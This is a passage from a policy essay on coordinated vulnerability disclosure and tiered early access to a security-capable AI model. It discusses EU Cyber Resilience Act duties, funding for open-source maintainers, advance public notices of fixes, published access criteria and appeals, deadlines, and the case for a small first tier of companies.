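If attackers find the flaw during an embargo, the organisers can no longer keep it secret from all governments. National teams would be told based on where the product is available, regardless of what their countries' companies buy from the manufacturer. That removes one opportunity for favouritism, but more people would know about a flaw that may have no patch, and the Dutch study suggests that some teams may not pass on what they learn.

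The Act also lets a national team delay the alert to other countries at the manufacturer's request. Some companies and governments had feared that sensitive details would spread across Europe. Ruohonen and Timmers think the conditions for a delay are so loose that most cases could qualify. They also ask who decides what counts as reliable evidence, since a manufacturer that decides for itself may report too little.

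Another part of the Act could matter more for Glasswing. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in someone else's component must report it to the component's maintainer. Anthropic's contract terms allow a Glasswing member that finds a flaw in an open-source library to repair its own copy and stay silent, but the Act would not allow this if the member shipped the library in Europe. But this duty isn't one of those that began in September, and it doesn't require the member to tell other companies that use the library.

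### Places and money for open source

Open-source projects need early access and enough people to make use of it. The Linux kernel's memorandum for hardware flaws partly solves the access problem, because it lets developers join without a company to sign a contract for them. A similar arrangement would have let Intel include Debian in 2017. Early access won't suit every project, though. OpenBSD turned down the linux-distros list partly because its unpaid developers had no time for it.

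Access to AI models is harder to secure. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends giving independent researchers tools for checking open-source code. But it expects these researchers to be among the first to lose access if a model becomes much more dangerous, because there are so many of them to oversee. As a compromise, it suggests supervised online workspaces where researchers could use the model while the developer watched for misuse.

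Zemlin expected free access to bring maintainers in, but price has turned out to be the smaller obstacle. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* concludes that the limits on progress are now checking reports, maintainers' time and installing patches, rather than finding flaws. A Lawfare article from the *Asymmetry by Design* team made a related complaint, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for turning access into better defence at the organisations that needed it most.

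Paying people to repair flaws is expensive. Anthropic's $4 million in donations would come to about $5,900 per project if the recipients split it equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November. That might buy a couple of weeks of a skilled engineer's time. The $100 million in credits is 25 times as much, but it could add to volunteers' work if other people spend it on finding more flaws. An AI company that reports flaws in bulk should therefore pay for some of the repairs or report flaws more slowly.

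### A warning without the details

FIRST describes a middle course between secrecy and publication. The vendor announces that a fix is coming, names the product and the worst possible effect, and gives a date. It withholds details that would help someone find the flaw, such as its type or the changed code. Operators can then identify the machines they need to patch and make sure someone is at work that day.

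On 28 April 2016, two years after Heartbleed, OpenSSL publicly announced that it would release fixes for several serious flaws on 3 May. Oracle publishes fixes every quarter and releases a summary of the affected products five days ahead. Everyone gets these warnings at the same time, so the vendor doesn't need a list of recipients and its friends gain no advantage.

A public notice in the first days of January 2018 would have helped hosting companies and US-CERT prepare for 9 January. It would also have added to the speculation about the Linux patches, and might have ended the embargo a day or two sooner. A similar notice in July 2017 would have been reckless, because nobody had a fix and people could have spent months searching for the flaw.

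Such notices have to come before the fix. Once the fix is public, as it was with Copy Fail, a notice also prompts attackers to look for it.

Smaller companies could benefit from the same kind of notice from Glasswing's members. Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Industry Is Having Five Conversations About Glasswing*, an opinion piece, complains that mid-sized companies won't get early word when a member patches software they also run. A regular schedule like Oracle's would be more useful than separate warnings, because thousands of flaws await repair and people would soon ignore a warning for each one.

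### Public criteria and appeals

FIRST advises everyone involved in disclosure to publish their policies, including timelines and thresholds. The linux-distros list and the Xen Project already publish their membership rules, and Anthropic has published the rules for its three access tiers since October. When rules are public, a rejected applicant can point to a member that meets them no better than it does. In April, a European bank had no way to find out why Anthropic had chosen JPMorganChase.

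Appeals are harder to arrange for an embargo, because people can't appeal against a decision they don't know about. A standing list avoids this problem. Debian, for example, could apply to join a chip maker's list and contest a refusal openly before there was any secret to protect. Someone other than the person who refused the application should hear the appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which lets them fix mistakes in their application but doesn't correct for a biased reviewer.

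Publishing names could make the members targets, as Anthropic's partners feared. An organiser can instead publish the criteria and the number of members of each kind, then release the names when the embargo or restricted period ends. That would be too late to help anyone left out, but the organiser would know it eventually had to defend the list.

Reviewing applications takes staff, and applicants will learn to tailor their answers to the criteria. *Asymmetry by Design* warns that unclear or unfair tiers could provoke lawsuits and widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. Publishing the criteria makes lawsuits less likely, but it reduces the risk of a wider gap only if poor applicants can meet them, which is doubtful when the requirements include costly security certificates.

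### A date for wider access

*Asymmetry by Design* suggests that AI companies agree on a standard head start, such as 90 days for major software developers to search their own systems with a new model, and cites coordinated disclosure as a possible precedent. A 90-day head start from Glasswing's launch on 7 April would have ended on 6 July. Verified individuals had to wait until 6 October, about twice as long.

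Anthropic set itself a 90-day limit for reporting on Glasswing, according to Just Security. But Axios reported in June that Anthropic had given no timeline for a two-tier programme like OpenAI's. Researchers waiting for access couldn't tell whether to plan for weeks or a year.

A fixed date could arrive before the safeguards are ready. Releasing a dangerous model on schedule could expose far more people than a vendor's missed disclosure deadline, which leaves that vendor's users exposed to one flaw. A fixed date therefore makes more sense for vetted applicants than for the general public.

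Deadlines also tend to slip, as Google's did twice for Meltdown. Extensions are sometimes right, but each one should require the organiser to review who is on the early-access list. If Google had extended its 30 August deadline only on condition that Intel told every affected kernel project, FreeBSD would have had about four months' notice instead of 11 days. The same condition would suit an AI company that wants more time to work on safeguards before a general release, since it could admit more vetted defenders in the meantime.

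### The case for a small first tier

With an AI model, one dishonest or careless customer may be enough to cause serious harm. A thief who steals a Glasswing member's password could use the model to write exploits for software the member has never worked with. Closing the account would stop further use, but the thief would keep what they had already learned. Each additional customer adds an account to protect, and *Asymmetry by Design* notes that the chosen defenders become attractive targets. A dozen large companies with their own security departments are easier to vet and watch than thousands of volunteers.

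A small group can also protect many people quickly. *Asymmetry by Design* cites Apple's 2.35 billion active devices and Microsoft's more than 1.4 billion. When these companies fix a flaw, they protect users who could never have found it themselves, however good their tools. If Anthropic had spent April assessing every plausible applicant, Apple and Microsoft would have started later and nobody else would have been safer.

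Mosk's results fit this argument fairly well. Members disclosed more flaws, and their disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled relative to those of Chinese companies.

This is a good case for starting with a dozen companies and keeping the most dangerous abilities restricted for longer. It is a weaker case for Intel's list, because most of the people Intel left out needed to know about only one set of flaws and could have fixed them. It also does not justify keeping the first tier small once the company has had time to check other applicants. The argument depends on members sharing what they find, so they should have to agree to report flaws in other people's components to the maintainers before they get access.
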